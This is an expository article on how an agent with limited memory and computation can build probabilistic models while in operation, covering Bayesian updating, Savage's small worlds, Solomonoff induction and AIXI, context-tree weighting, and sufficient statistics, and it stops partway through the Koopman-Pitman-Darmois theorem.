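# How an Agent with Limited Memory and Computation Can Build Its Own Probabilistic Models

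## What is the problem of building probabilistic models while in operation?

A probabilistic model is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible observation. Weather services use such models to forecast rain, and insurers use them to forecast claims. In both cases, people usually choose the form of the model in advance, and a computer then fits it to stored records. The problem of building models while in operation arises when nobody has chosen or fitted a model beforehand. The agent, which may be a person, an animal, a robot or a program, must build its own models as observations come in and use them to forecast what it will observe next, with limited memory and computing time.

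Most work on the problem starts from Bayesian inference, the standard method for revising probabilities using evidence. A simple example with a coin shows how it works.

### One update, with numbers

A box holds two kinds of coin in equal numbers: fair ones, and weighted ones that land heads 80% of the time. Someone draws a coin and tosses it, and it lands heads. The *prior* is the probability of each hypothesis before the toss, here 0.5 for "fair" and 0.5 for "weighted". The *likelihood* is the probability that a hypothesis gives to what happened, here 0.5 if the coin is fair and 0.8 if it is weighted. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and divides by the total, so that the results sum to one. For hypotheses $H_1, H_2, \dots$ and an observation D:

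$$P(H_i \mid D) = \frac{P(H_i)\,P(D \mid H_i)}{P(H_1)\,P(D \mid H_1) + P(H_2)\,P(D \mid H_2) + \cdots}$$

The products are 0.25 and 0.40, which add up to 0.65. The *posterior*, the probability after the evidence, is therefore about 0.38 for "fair" and 0.62 for "weighted". It becomes the prior for the next toss. To forecast that toss, the reasoner averages the two hypotheses' forecasts, using the posteriors as weights, and gets about 0.68 for heads. Statisticians call this average a mixture.

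Each hypothesis about the box is a complete model with no unknown numbers, but most models have some. For example, "the tosses are independent, and each lands heads with the same unknown probability θ" is a model with one *parameter*, θ. The rest of the model is its *structure*, meaning which variables there are and how they depend on one another. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024), a research programme for agents that learn models of their surroundings, also includes hidden states, which are the current values of variables that the agent does not observe directly.

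Bayesians compare models that have free parameters by their *marginal likelihood*, the probability that a model gives to the data, averaged over its parameters. If every value of θ is equally probable beforehand, the model with unknown θ gives two heads in a row a probability of 1/3, while the fair-coin model gives 1/4. If the next toss is a tail, the fair-coin model gives the whole sequence the higher probability, 1/8 against 1/12, because the other model's average includes all the values of θ that fit badly. Da Costa and colleagues write the logarithm of the marginal likelihood as accuracy minus complexity, where accuracy is how well the posterior beliefs fit the data and complexity is how far those beliefs had to move from the prior.

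### What the update takes for granted

Suppose the coin from the box alternates between heads and tails for twenty tosses, starting with heads. Each head-tail pair multiplies the odds in favour of "fair" by 0.25/0.16. After ten pairs the odds are about 87 to 1, so the reasoner is 99% sure that the coin is fair and gives heads a probability of 0.503 on the next toss. Anyone watching would bet on heads. The reasoner has calculated correctly, but its list of hypotheses did not include "the tosses alternate", and Bayes' rule divides probability only among the hypotheses on the list.

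*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), a study of Bayesian inference by language models, states the problem formally. A hypothesis outside the current set has a prior of zero, so its posterior is also zero, and under strict updating the set can only shrink. The study's program for playing Twenty Questions adds newly generated candidates as the answers come in, an acknowledged departure from strict Bayesian updating. Strict updating would require starting with every conceivable target, and a language model cannot list them all.

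More flexible versions of the rule do not explain where hypotheses come from either. Wu (2026), in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, discusses the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's example of a person who looks at a cloth by candlelight and revises the probabilities that it is green, blue or violet. Jeffrey's rule can handle such vague evidence, but the person already had the three hypotheses before looking, and the rule does not explain where those hypotheses came from. Wu is mainly interested in the origin of the idea of causal necessity, but the point applies to hypotheses of any kind.

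The update also needs a likelihood for each hypothesis. "There is something odd about this coin" may well be true, but it assigns no probability to heads, so the update cannot use it. The update needs access to the evidence as well. A reasoner who remembers only "ten heads, ten tails" has everything relevant to choosing between "fair" and "weighted", but the count is nearly useless for judging whether the flips alternated, since 184,756 sequences share it and only two of them alternate.

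### The three demands

The alternating coin is a small example of the whole problem. A satisfactory agent must produce models that were not on its initial list (novelty), use only a fixed memory and a fixed amount of computation per observation (budget), and make forecasts that end up close to those of correct probabilistic inference (accuracy).

An agent with M bits of memory has at most $2^M$ possible memory states. After each observation, it computes a new state from the old state and the observation. It computes its next forecast from the new state alone, so it cannot use any information about past observations that this state does not retain.

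Accuracy needs a yardstick. Laskey (2013), in *The Bounded Bayesian*, a paper that dates from 1992, supplies one. Let Ω be the set of all models that the agent could ever come to consider, and let $\alpha_{\omega,t}$ be the weight of model ω after t observations. The ideal agent would repeat the coin calculation over the whole of Ω and forecast with the mixture:

$$\alpha_{\omega,t} = \frac{P_\omega(x_t \mid \text{past})\,\alpha_{\omega,t-1}}{\sum_{\omega'} P_{\omega'}(x_t \mid \text{past})\,\alpha_{\omega',t-1}}, \qquad P(x_{t+1} \mid \text{past}) = \sum_{\omega} \alpha_{\omega,t}\,P_\omega(x_{t+1} \mid \text{past})$$

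The real agent cannot compute this sum, because it cannot hold all of Ω at once. Laskey used the mixture to judge a search that holds only two models at a time, and treated it as what the agent would prefer to use if it could, not as what the agent believes. One natural measure of the shortfall is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. On the alternating coin, a forecaster who is sure the coin is fair loses one bit on every toss, while one who knows the pattern loses nothing after the first.

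Any two of the demands are much easier to meet without the third. Give up novelty, and the box of coins is already an example: the agent stores a single number, the odds between "fair" and "weighted", and multiplies it once per toss. Apart from rounding, its forecasts are exactly those of full Bayesian inference. (This works because the models are tiny. In a large model, exact inference can be too costly even when the list is fixed.)

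An agent without limits on memory and computation can record every toss. If it first considers the hypothesis that heads and tails alternate after it has seen 20 tosses, it can give that hypothesis a prior of, say, 0.01 and calculate the weight it would now have if it had been included from the start. That weight is above 0.999, so the agent's forecast for heads jumps from about one half to nearly one. But the record grows with every toss, and after a million tosses, scoring each new hypothesis takes about a million multiplications.

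The task is trivial if forecasts don't have to be accurate. An agent that keeps only the last toss and makes up a new rule at random each time is inventive and needs very little memory or computation, but its forecasts are worthless.

A program can only write models in the language it has, so every "new" model was in some sense available from the beginning. A model can therefore be new only in the sense that the agent could express it but had not written it down or weighed it. A memory of 1,000 bits, for example, can hold any one of more than $10^{300}$ descriptions, but not a separate weight for each. According to Wu, the psychologists Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum made the same distinction in 2007, between the hypotheses that are possible in a model of learning and those currently under consideration.

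### Estimation, selection and offline training

Three well-studied problems resemble this one closely enough to cause confusion.

In parameter estimation, the model's structure is given and only its parameter values are unknown. If every value of θ is equally probable beforehand, a learner that has seen h heads in n tosses forecasts heads with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2) and needs to store only two counts. For the alternating coin, this forecast is 11/22 after twenty tosses, and it stays near one half however many more tosses follow.

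Model selection picks the best structure from a given list. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) describes a refined version in which the agent seeks the observations that would best distinguish its candidate models and commits to one only when the evidence passes a threshold. The paper discusses a threshold of 16 natural units of log evidence, at which the winning model is at least $e^{16}$, or nearly nine million, times more probable than its rivals. It identifies how to specify the model space, from which the candidates are drawn, as an outstanding issue.

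In offline training, all the data are stored before the first forecast is due, and the learner can go through them any number of times. Such a learner may well discover alternation, and so meet the demand for novelty, but it never has to decide what to forget while forecasts are due. For this reason, Da Costa and colleagues treat learning structure from a static dataset separately, before they turn to agents.

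None of these covers model generation, the step that adds a candidate to the list. Two recent systems clearly separate this step from evaluation. In *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026), a language model receives the observations, the current models with their scores, and the gaps between each model's forecasts and the data. It proposes one new formula, and a separate Bayesian program fits and scores it. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) uses Bayes' rule to move probability among the models in its pool and turns to a language model for new ones only when the pool's errors grow too large. It then scores the new models and, if the pool's size is capped, keeps the best. The cap doesn't limit the amount of data, because scoring a new model still requires the earlier observations. The prompt in *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* also includes all the public data so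 far. So both systems can generate new models and evaluate them by an exact rule, but neither works within a fixed memory.

### Small worlds and the grand world

An agent with limited memory and computation always works with a model that leaves things out. The classic discussion of such models is by the statistician Leonard Savage, whose axioms are the usual foundation for Bayesian decision theory. In *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972; first published 1954) defines a state of the world as a description that leaves out no relevant aspect. A small world, in his sense, groups states together without removing any. For example, a dozen eggs, each good or rotten, have $2^{12}$ possible states. Someone who cares only about the one brown egg needs only two, and "the brown egg is rotten" then stands for $2^{11}$ states of the larger world.

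The grand world, at the other extreme, is detailed enough for a person to decide in advance how to live, with a plan for every contingency. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous", since people cannot even plan a picnic or play chess that way. People instead choose a small world and plan ahead within it. Savage admitted that he could not state criteria for choosing small worlds, and suspected that the choice might always rest on judgment and experience.

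Huttegger (2017), in *Large Worlds*, extends the distinction from decisions to learning. In a small world the learner knows the structure of its situation, while in a large one it cannot anticipate every aspect that might matter. His example, from Richard Price's appendix to Bayes' essay, is a person "just brought forth into this world" who watches the sun set for the first time and has no idea whether it will come back.

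Why should anyone trust the probabilities that come out of a small world? Savage showed that internal consistency is not reason enough. Take his character Jones, who would like a convertible, and add some numbers that are not Savage's. The car is worth 3 units to Jones if he gets a long vacation in a warm part of the country and 1 unit if he does not, and the vacation has a probability of 1/2. A small-world analysis treats "wins a convertible" as a prize of one fixed value. Savage's formula for the probability Q that such an analysis reads off Jones's preferences among bets is

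$$Q(B) = \frac{E(\text{value of prize} \mid B)\,P(B)}{E(\text{value of prize})} = \frac{3 \times 0.5}{3 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 0.5} = 0.75$$

where B is the vacation. The small world yields 3/4 for an event whose probability in the grand world is 1/2, and no test of consistency inside the small world will expose the error. Savage's name for a small world that obeys all his axioms, whether or not its probabilities match those of the grand world, is a pseudo-microcosm. It is a true microcosm only if they do match, and for that the value of the prizes must not depend on the events the person is betting on. With numbered tickets in a lottery drum this is plainly so. In general, Savage conceded, nobody can check the condition "without taking the grand world much too seriously". He thought the danger of being fooled remote, but still saw "ground for caution".

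Binmore (2017) notes in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that Savage's axioms require a person's decisions to be consistent with one another but do not address accuracy. Physicists, by contrast, keep both quantum theory and relativity, which conflict where they overlap, because each predicts well in its own domain. Binmore also argues that the usual defence of Bayes' rule fails outside small worlds. The defence assumes that the reasoner has already thought through every piece of information that might arrive, so changing her mind later would be inconsistent. If she could not do this, and then meets an event whose implications she never explored, she would be foolish not to think again. Nobody blames Newton, for example, for failing to consider that velocities near the speed of light do not simply add.

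Binmore's argument shows only that the standard justification for Bayesian updating does not apply in a large world, not that updating goes wrong there. This is still awkward for an agent that generates its own models, because the justification does not cover the moment when a new model arrives.

Savage's account also fits such an agent imperfectly because he speaks of neglecting distinctions, as if the person could see them and chose to ignore them. Modica (1991), in *Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective Models*, replies that real decision makers are not aware of the missing distinctions, though they may suspect that some exist. None of the models used by the reasoner with the alternating coin had a variable for the order of the tosses, so it never chose to ignore order. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, gives up the search for a general warrant. He treats a small world as something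 people construct, and an analysis inside it as an argument by analogy with a gambler in a pure game of chance. That argument may or may not be cogent in a given case. This seems a fair account of what a human analyst does, but it is of little use to a machine that has to decide thousands of times a day, with no analyst present, whether to keep trusting its current model.

### Why the problem counts as open

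There is established theory for each of these demands. Probability theory determines what an ideal forecaster with a complete list of models and a complete record of observations should predict. Statisticians have worked out in detail what a learner can safely discard when the models are fixed, and there is a large literature on searching for models. But there is no accepted theory that specifies which models an agent with M bits of memory and a fixed amount of computation per step should propose and what it should remember for use with them, and that bounds how far its forecasts will fall short of the mixture over Ω.

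Laskey wrote in 1992 that there was very little formal theory about how to construct and revise small-world models. Laskey also posed two questions that any such theory has to answer: what justifies probabilistic reasoning inside a small world if the justifications assume coherence in the grand world, and what theory governs the choice of the small world? Twenty-five years later, Binmore still found no formal model of how a reasoner should allocate limited computing capacity to events it has not thought through. Da Costa and colleagues call the choice of the right kind of model for an agent an open problem.

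Part of the difficulty is that the demand for accuracy is not fully specified. Accuracy is measured relative to Ω, so someone has to say what Ω contains. An outside observer can do this and then measure how badly the agent is doing, but the agent cannot, because it has no list of everything it might one day think of.

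## Why not begin with every possible hypothesis?

Bayes' rule never adds a hypothesis to the agent's list, so one remedy is to start with a complete list. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to do this, now called Solomonoff induction. The agent begins with every model that a computer program can express, so it only has to reweight its models and never has to invent one.

### A mixture over all programs

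Imagine a universal computer, one that can run any program, and feed it the results of fair coin flips as its input. The chance that the flips spell out a particular program p, which is |p| bits long, is $2^{-|p|}$. Solomonoff's probability for a string of observations x is the chance that the computer prints something that starts with x. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, write it as

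$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\ \text{starts with}\ x} 2^{-|p|}$$

where U(p) is what program p prints. To forecast the next bit, the agent divides the probability of the string extended by that bit by the probability of the string so far. Short programs dominate, since each additional bit of length halves a program's weight. The sum also covers models of random processes, because a program can use the remaining flips as its own source of chance. Program lengths depend on the choice of universal computer, but switching to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between the two.

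The method's main attraction is a guarantee that holds for every mixture, whatever models are in it. Suppose a mixture gives model ρ the prior weight $w_\rho$. Its probability for a whole sequence x is the weighted sum of all its models' probabilities. No term in that sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one term:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\,\nu(x) \;\ge\; w_\rho\,\rho(x) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad -\log_2 \xi(x) \;\le\; -\log_2 \rho(x) + \log_2 \frac{1}{w_\rho}$$

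A forecaster's probability for a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities it gives to successive observations, so $-\log_2 \xi(x)$ is the mixture's total log loss. This loss exceeds that of a hypothesis ρ with prior $w_\rho$ by at most $\log_2(1/w_\rho)$ bits, however long the sequence is. For example, if the alternating-coin hypothesis has a prior of 0.01, the mixture loses at most 6.7 bits more than someone who knew the pattern from the start.

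This derivation doesn't require any of the models to be true. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, treats the models as experts and the posterior weights as trust in them. The forecaster starts copying a better expert before it loses more than the permitted number of bits.

In Solomonoff's mixture, $\log_2(1/w_\rho)$ is roughly the length of the shortest program for ρ. If a 50-bit program prints alternating bits, the mixture loses at most about 50 bits on a million alternating tosses, while a forecaster who is sure the coin is fair loses a million. If a computable process generates the data, the forecasts also approach the true probabilities. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) proves that the expected sum of the forecasts' squared errors over all time is at most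 0.69 times the length in bits of the shortest description of that process. For a 50-bit description, the forecast is off by 0.1 or more at most about 3,500 times on average, however long the agent runs.

This seems to dispose of the demand for novelty, because every computable pattern already has a weight before the first observation arrives.

### Why nobody can run it

No program can compute Solomonoff's mixture M. If one could, a second program could use it to calculate M's forecast before each bit and then print whichever bit has the lower probability under M. M would give each printed bit a probability of at most 1/2, so its loss would grow by at least one bit per step forever. But the second program is also on Solomonoff's list, so M's total loss can never exceed roughly that program's length, which contradicts the unlimited growth.

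A program can run all other programs in parallel and add each one's weight to the total when its output matches x. Leike and Hutter show that forecasts computed this way converge on the right answer in the limit. However, no one knows at any point how close the current answer is.

An opponent can defeat any deterministic forecasting program by running a copy of it and doing the opposite of what the copy predicts. The opponent needs only slightly more memory and time than the forecaster, so no bounded agent can learn to predict every process that is about as simple as the agent. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) notes that, in general, a predictor that succeeds on every sequence in a class of this kind must itself lie outside the class.

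The usual way to make Solomonoff's mixture computable is to limit the programs, though researchers have also trained neural networks to imitate it. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a theoretical agent that uses a version of the mixture to choose actions that bring reward, and AIXItl is its computable variant. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, AIXItl runs all $2^l$ programs of up to l bits in every cycle, allows each one t steps, and follows the one with the best output. Before it starts, it searches through proofs of up to a set length to find which programs qualify. According to *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, the setup takes about $l_P^2\,2^{l_P}$ steps, where $l_P$ is the maximum length of a proof, and each cycle takes about $2^l \cdot t$.

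AIXItl does formally have a fixed budget. But with l = 100 bits, about the length of a dozen typed characters, there are about $10^{30}$ programs, and a computer that performs $10^{18}$ steps per second would need some 40,000 years to advance each of them by one step. The agent has also given up novelty again, since it can never add a program longer than l.

Speed priors penalise slow programs instead of excluding them. Filan and colleagues define one in which the weight of a program p is $2^{-|p|}$ divided by the time p takes to print the sequence x, so a program that takes twice as long counts half as much. They prove that if some program can generate the sequence in polynomial time (in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of its length), the errors of a predictor with this prior grow no faster than the logarithm of the sequence's length. They prove a weaker bound for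 random processes whose probabilities are similarly easy to estimate.

The predictor takes far more time to compute than the processes it predicts. Filan and colleagues' method for computing this prior takes doubly exponential time, and a version of the opponent argument shows that no method could do it in polynomial time. An older speed prior by Jürgen Schmidhuber takes exponential time in general and polynomial time on sequences that are themselves easy to compute. Filan and colleagues could not establish whether this older prior predicts random processes well.

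A 1989 design by Vladimir Vovk needs less computation. It runs in polynomial time, but the designer must fix in advance how complex and how slow the models may be, and the predictor has no guarantee on anything that exceeds those limits.

### Context-tree weighting

The best-known practical method, context-tree weighting (Willems and colleagues, 1995), restricts the class of models much further. It mixes over models in which the next bit depends on a limited number of preceding bits. Each model is a tree that specifies how far to look back. For example, the forecaster might look only at the last toss if it was heads, but also at the toss before if it was tails. Every route through the tree ends in a leaf, which has its own probability for the next bit. Stopping early where possible saves many parameters. *Bayesian context trees* (Kontoyiannis, Mertzanis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example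 with three symbols and a memory of five steps, in which a tree with 13 leaves has 26 parameters, while a full table would have 486.

To learn the probability at a leaf, the method uses the Krichevsky-Trofimov estimator. If a zeros and b ones have followed the leaf's context so far, the estimate is

$$P(\text{next bit} = 1) = \frac{b + \tfrac12}{a + b + 1}$$

This is the Bayesian forecast under a prior for the unknown probability that favours values near 0 and 1. It moves toward 0 or 1 somewhat faster than the rule (h + 1)/(n + 2), which comes from a uniform prior. After three ones in a row, it gives another one a probability of 0.875 instead of 0.8. *Universal Estimation of the Fisher Information for Processes with Memory* (2026) applies this method to alphabets of any finite size.

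The remaining task is to average over the trees. Let $P_{kt}(s)$ be the probability that the estimator gives to all the bits that have followed context s, and let s0 and s1 be the two contexts that extend s one step further into the past. With a maximum depth of D, the algorithm computes a weighted probability for each context:

$$P_w(s) = \begin{cases} P_{kt}(s) & \text{if } s \text{ has length } D \\[4pt] \tfrac12\,P_{kt}(s) + \tfrac12\,P_w(s0)\,P_w(s1) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

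The first half of the lower line represents the option to stop here, and the second half represents the option to split further. At the root, where the context is empty, $P_w$ is the probability that the whole mixture assigns to the data.

Seven tosses of the alternating coin give 1010101, where 1 means heads. With a maximum depth of 1, the first toss serves only as context, which leaves six bits to explain.

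| Context | Bits that followed it | $P_{kt}$ |
|---|---|---|
| none (the root) | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 5/1024 |
| after a 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 5/16 |
| after a 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 5/16 |

The "stop" half contributes ½ × 5/1024 = 5/2048, and the "split" half contributes ½ × 5/16 × 5/16 = 100/2048. The total is 105/2048, so the posterior probability that the last toss matters is 100/105, or about 95%. The last toss was a 1, so the split model forecasts a 0 with probability 7/8, while the other model forecasts it with probability 1/2. The mixture forecasts a 0 with probability 6/7, so the forecaster expects the tosses to alternate even though nobody suggested that pattern.

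The number of models grows very quickly with depth. A tree of depth at most $D$ either stops at the root or splits into two trees of depth at most $D - 1$, so the number of trees is $N_D = N_{D-1}^2 + 1$, with $N_0 = 1$. For depths 0 to 5, this gives 1, 2, 5, 26, 677 and 458,330 trees. Yet at depth 5, each new bit changes the counts at only 6 nodes, those on the path from the root to the current five-bit context, and the algorithm recomputes $P_w$ only along that path. According to Veness and colleagues, the time per bit is proportional to $D$, whereas adding up the trees one by one would take time of the order of $2^{2^D}$.

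The result is still the exact mixture, so the loss bound still holds. The recursion halves a tree's prior weight for each node above the maximum depth D. When D = 5, the tree that looks only at the last toss has three such nodes and a weight of 1/8, so the mixture's loss is never more than 3 bits greater than that tree's. The mixture's loss is at most 31 bits greater than that of the best of all 458,330 trees.

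This is possible because the models share parts. The probability that a tree assigns to the data is a product with one factor per leaf, and the factor for a given context is the same in every tree that has that leaf. The prior is also a product over nodes, so the distributive law turns a sum over hundreds of thousands of products into a short chain of additions and multiplications. The calculation assumes that the next bit depends on at most the last D bits, and that the bits that follow one leaf's context carry no information about the probability of the next bit at another leaf.

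Programs in general do not break into shared parts like this, and many simple patterns lie outside the class. For example, suppose a coin lands tails six times, then heads six times, and repeats. When the last five tosses were tails, a tree of depth 5 cannot distinguish a run with one toss left from a run that has just ended. Even when fully trained, it loses four bits in every cycle of twelve tosses. Depth 6 would fix this, but the algorithm cannot go beyond its initial depth.

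Memory limits how generous the initial depth can be. A full tree has $2^{D+1} - 1$ nodes, which is 63 at depth 5 and about two million at depth 20. Implementations save space by creating nodes only for contexts that have occurred. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) gives a limit on the number of nodes that grows in proportion to the depth times the number of observations, in practice far fewer than a full tree would have. This is how Kontoyiannis and colleagues could analyse about four million samples of neural activity with depths of up to 1,500. The saving does not help an agent that runs indefinitely in a fixed memory, because new contexts keep turning up. With room for a million nodes, such an agent can be sure of a depth of 18 and no more. (Strictly, even the counts outgrow a fixed memory, though they need only one more bit each time they double.)

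*Context-tree weighting for real-valued time series* (2021) extends the idea from bits to real-valued measurements. It sorts past values into a few categories to form the contexts, which keeps the averaging exact. Veness and colleagues built a working approximation of AIXI that uses a version of the algorithm in place of Solomonoff's mixture.

### Inferring the past from the present memory

Solomonoff's formula takes the complete string of past observations as its input, but an agent that has only its present memory state must infer the past as well as the future. The online post *Solomonoff induction without perfect memory* adapts the formula to such an agent and represents the memory state as a single whole number. Each hypothesis is a program that generates a sequence of these numbers, and it counts only if the agent's present state appears in the sequence.

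Two kinds of useless hypothesis could then do well. One is a program that prints the present state over and over, as if time did not pass. The other, which the author calls the "Boltzmann brain" hypothesis, is a very short program whose sequence reaches the right state only after a very long time, without any of the history that the memory seems to record. The author therefore reduces a hypothesis's weight the later the present state appears in its sequence. This favors the repeating program, which produces the state immediately, but that program is long because it must contain the whole memory state. The "Boltzmann brain" program is short but loses weight for reaching the state so late. The author chose the form of the penalty so that both end up at about the same disadvantage.

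The post ignores computing limits, so the new method, like the old one, is impossible to run. The post also doesn't address what an agent should keep in memory. A commenter suggested storing the past as the shortest program that reproduces it, but no general procedure can find that program. The author also considers an agent that applies the method repeatedly without recording anything. The regularities this agent relies on can drift at random between steps, and it could never notice.

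### The world is larger than the agent

Demski and Garrabrant argue that even with unlimited computation, an agent that is part of its world could not store one true hypothesis about that world, let alone every possible hypothesis. The agent is smaller than the world, and an exact model of the world would have to include both the agent and the model itself. This is a problem because the standard guarantees for Bayesian reasoning assume *realizability*, meaning that the prior gives the true world some probability.

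*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) formalizes this relation by modeling the agent as one computation running inside an environment that can carry out any computation. AIXI has the same difficulty despite its unlimited computing power. Its list contains only environments that programs can at least approximate from below, and AIXI itself is not among them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that a world containing a second AIXI may therefore not be on the first one's list, in which case guarantees that assume realizability no longer apply. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that the truth is still missing from the list when the agent predicts its own actions along with its observations, because AIXI does not choose its actions by sampling from its own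 beliefs.

The loss bound holds even when the true hypothesis is missing, because its derivation doesn't assume that the true hypothesis is included. But Demski and Garrabrant list several other problems that can arise, including posteriors that oscillate forever and poor estimates of averages, hidden variables and causes. A fair coin can produce the oscillation. Suppose the only two hypotheses are that heads has probability 1/3 and that it has probability 2/3. Each head doubles the odds in favour of 2/3 and each tail halves them, so the odds depend only on the difference between the numbers of heads and tails. With a fair coin, that difference becomes arbitrarily large in both directions and keeps returning to zero. The reasoner becomes almost certain of one false hypothesis, later becomes almost certain of the other, and never settles. Its total loss stays within one bit of the better hypothesis's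 loss, but both hypotheses predict the coin poorly.

The natural reply is that a forecaster needs only a good model of what it will observe, which can be much smaller than a true model of the world. The alternating coin contains an enormous number of atoms, yet a rule that uses only the last toss predicts it perfectly. Demski and Garrabrant partly agree. They expect a limited agent to use high-level models, of tables and chairs rather than particles. They also allow that a small agent might have the right laws of physics and starting conditions but work out the consequences only roughly, although a standard Bayesian is supposed to know all the consequences of its beliefs. In the discussion of *Embedded World-Models*, an online version of the same argument, readers suggested that an agent could model only part of its surroundings, or include a rough model of itself.

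The reply seems right about forecasting, but it does not make the original plan workable. The loss bound is only as good as the best model in the mixture, so an agent that can run only a small mixture has to find good models for it, either at the start or later.

Another participant in that discussion doubted that the ideal is even a useful guide, arguing that any averaging over programs that a real machine can carry out is itself just another program. On this view, Solomonoff's mixture describes only the extra advantage of averaging that no machine can do, so closeness to it cannot explain why a practical method works. Someone replied that searching every line of play to the end is infeasible in chess, but searching a few moves ahead and scoring the positions with a simple rule works quite well.

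Context-tree weighting only partly supports that answer. Its prior and loss bound have the same form as Solomonoff's, but its speed comes from the shared parts of the trees, and studying the universal mixture would not lead anyone to look for those. The mixture also doesn't help an agent that has several rough models of the same world and must decide when to switch to a more accurate one that needs more computation. Demski and Garrabrant say that standard probabilistic reasoning doesn't give a very good account of that decision.

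## When can past data be discarded without loss?

Context-tree weighting can discard all but the last few bits of its data without changing any forecast, because its counts hold everything else the forecasts depend on. An agent with a fixed memory would benefit if all its models worked this way, but only some of them can.

### Sufficient statistics

A *statistic* is any quantity calculated from the data, such as the number of heads. In the 1920s the statistician Ronald Fisher identified statistics that are as informative as the data themselves. Gayen and Kumar (2022), in *Generalized Fisher-Darmois-Koopman-Pitman Theorem and Rao-Blackwell Type Estimators for Power-Law Distributions*, give his definition: a statistic T is *sufficient* for a parameter θ if the probability of the data given T does not depend on θ. For example, the number of heads in twenty independent tosses is sufficient for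 the coin's bias, because all sequences with the same number of heads are equally probable whatever the bias is. Someone who knows only that there were ten heads could make up a sequence with ten heads and learn as much about the bias from it as from the real one.

The usual way to check for sufficiency is to factorise the probability of the data. According to MathWorld's *Fisher-Neyman Factorization Theorem*, T is sufficient if and only if

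$$f_\theta(x) = g_\theta(T(x))\,h(x)$$

where h does not depend on θ. A particular sequence with b heads and a tails has probability $\theta^b(1-\theta)^a$, so the two counts are sufficient and h(x) is simply 1. In Bayes' rule, h(x) multiplies every term in both the numerator and the denominator, and cancels. The posterior therefore depends on the data only through T, whatever the prior.

A summary that is good enough for learning a parameter may still lack information needed for forecasting. *Sufficient Statistics*, an online notebook entry, distinguishes parametric sufficiency from predictive sufficiency, which requires a summary to predict future observations as well as the whole past would. Suppose each coin toss depends on the one before it, with unknown probabilities of changing from 1 to 0 and from 0 to 1. The sequences 1010101 and 0101010 both contain three changes of each kind and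 no repeats, so they give the same posterior for those probabilities (if the first toss carries no information about them). But the next toss is probably a 0 after the first sequence and a 1 after the second. A forecaster must therefore remember the last toss as well as the counts.

### Three numbers for any amount of data

The Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, has two parameters: a mean μ and a variance σ². For n independent readings, the probability density is

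$$(2\pi\sigma^2)^{-n/2}\exp\left(-\frac{\sum x_i^2 - 2\mu\sum x_i + n\mu^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The calculation uses only the readings' count, their sum and the sum of their squares. An agent can update these three totals with each new reading and then delete the reading, so it stores only three numbers even after a million readings.

The calculation is simplest with a *conjugate* prior, which has the same mathematical form as the posterior. For the Gaussian, this prior has four numbers of its own:

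$$p(\mu,\sigma^2) \propto (\sigma^2)^{-a}\exp\left(-\frac{q - 2\mu s + k\mu^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

When the agent multiplies this prior by the density of the readings, the exponents add, so the posterior has the same form. The update changes $a$ to $a + n/2$, $k$ to $k + n$, $s$ to $s + \sum x_i$ and $q$ to $q + \sum x_i^2$. The agent estimates the mean as $s/k$ and the variance as $(q - s^2/k)/(2a - 5)$.

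Suppose an agent expects a room to be about 20 degrees and gives that expectation the weight of one reading. Its thermometer then shows 22, 24 and 23. The count is 3, the sum is 69 and the sum of squares is 1,589.

| | a | k | s | q | Estimated mean | Estimated variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the readings | 3.5 | 1 | 20 | 404 | 20 | 2 |
| After 22, 24 and 23 | 5 | 4 | 89 | 1,993 | 22.25 | 2.55 |
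| After a further reading of 21 | 5.5 | 5 | 110 | 2,434 | 22 | 2.33 |

The agent can calculate the last row from the row above it and the number 21, with no access to the first three readings.

### The Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem

The full data set is always a sufficient statistic, so the useful question is which models have one that stays the same size as the data grow. Bernard Koopman, Edwin Pitman and Georges Darmois each worked out the answer independently in the 1930s. Koopman (1936), in *On distributions admitting a sufficient statistic*, published one of the three versions. The theorem has these conditions:

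- The observations are independent draws from the same distribution $p_\theta$.
- The set of possible observations does not depend on θ.
- The observations are real numbers, and both the density and the summary vary smoothly with them.

Under these conditions, a sufficient statistic of fixed size exists if and only if the distributions form an *exponential family*. In Gayen and Kumar's notation, this means that

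$$p_\theta(x) = Z(\theta)\exp\big[h(x) + w(\theta)\cdot f(x)\big]$$

where f(x) is a fixed list of quantities calculated from one observation, w(θ) is a list of weights, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to one. The sufficient statistic is the sum of f(x) over the observations. Gaussian, Poisson and binomial distributions all have this form. (Such distributions also have the greatest possible entropy for given averages of f, relative to a base measure.)

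The exponential form arises because independent observations contribute separate terms to a sum. For a fixed reference value $\theta_0$, each observation x contributes a curve, $c_x(\theta) = \log p_\theta(x) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x)$, and Bayes' rule adds these curves to the prior log odds between θ and $\theta_0$. The resulting log odds are another way of writing the posterior. In the post *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois*, John Wentworth starts from the fact that any sufficient statistic determines the posterior, which is itself a sufficient statistic. A sufficient summary of D numbers must therefore determine the sum of the curves.

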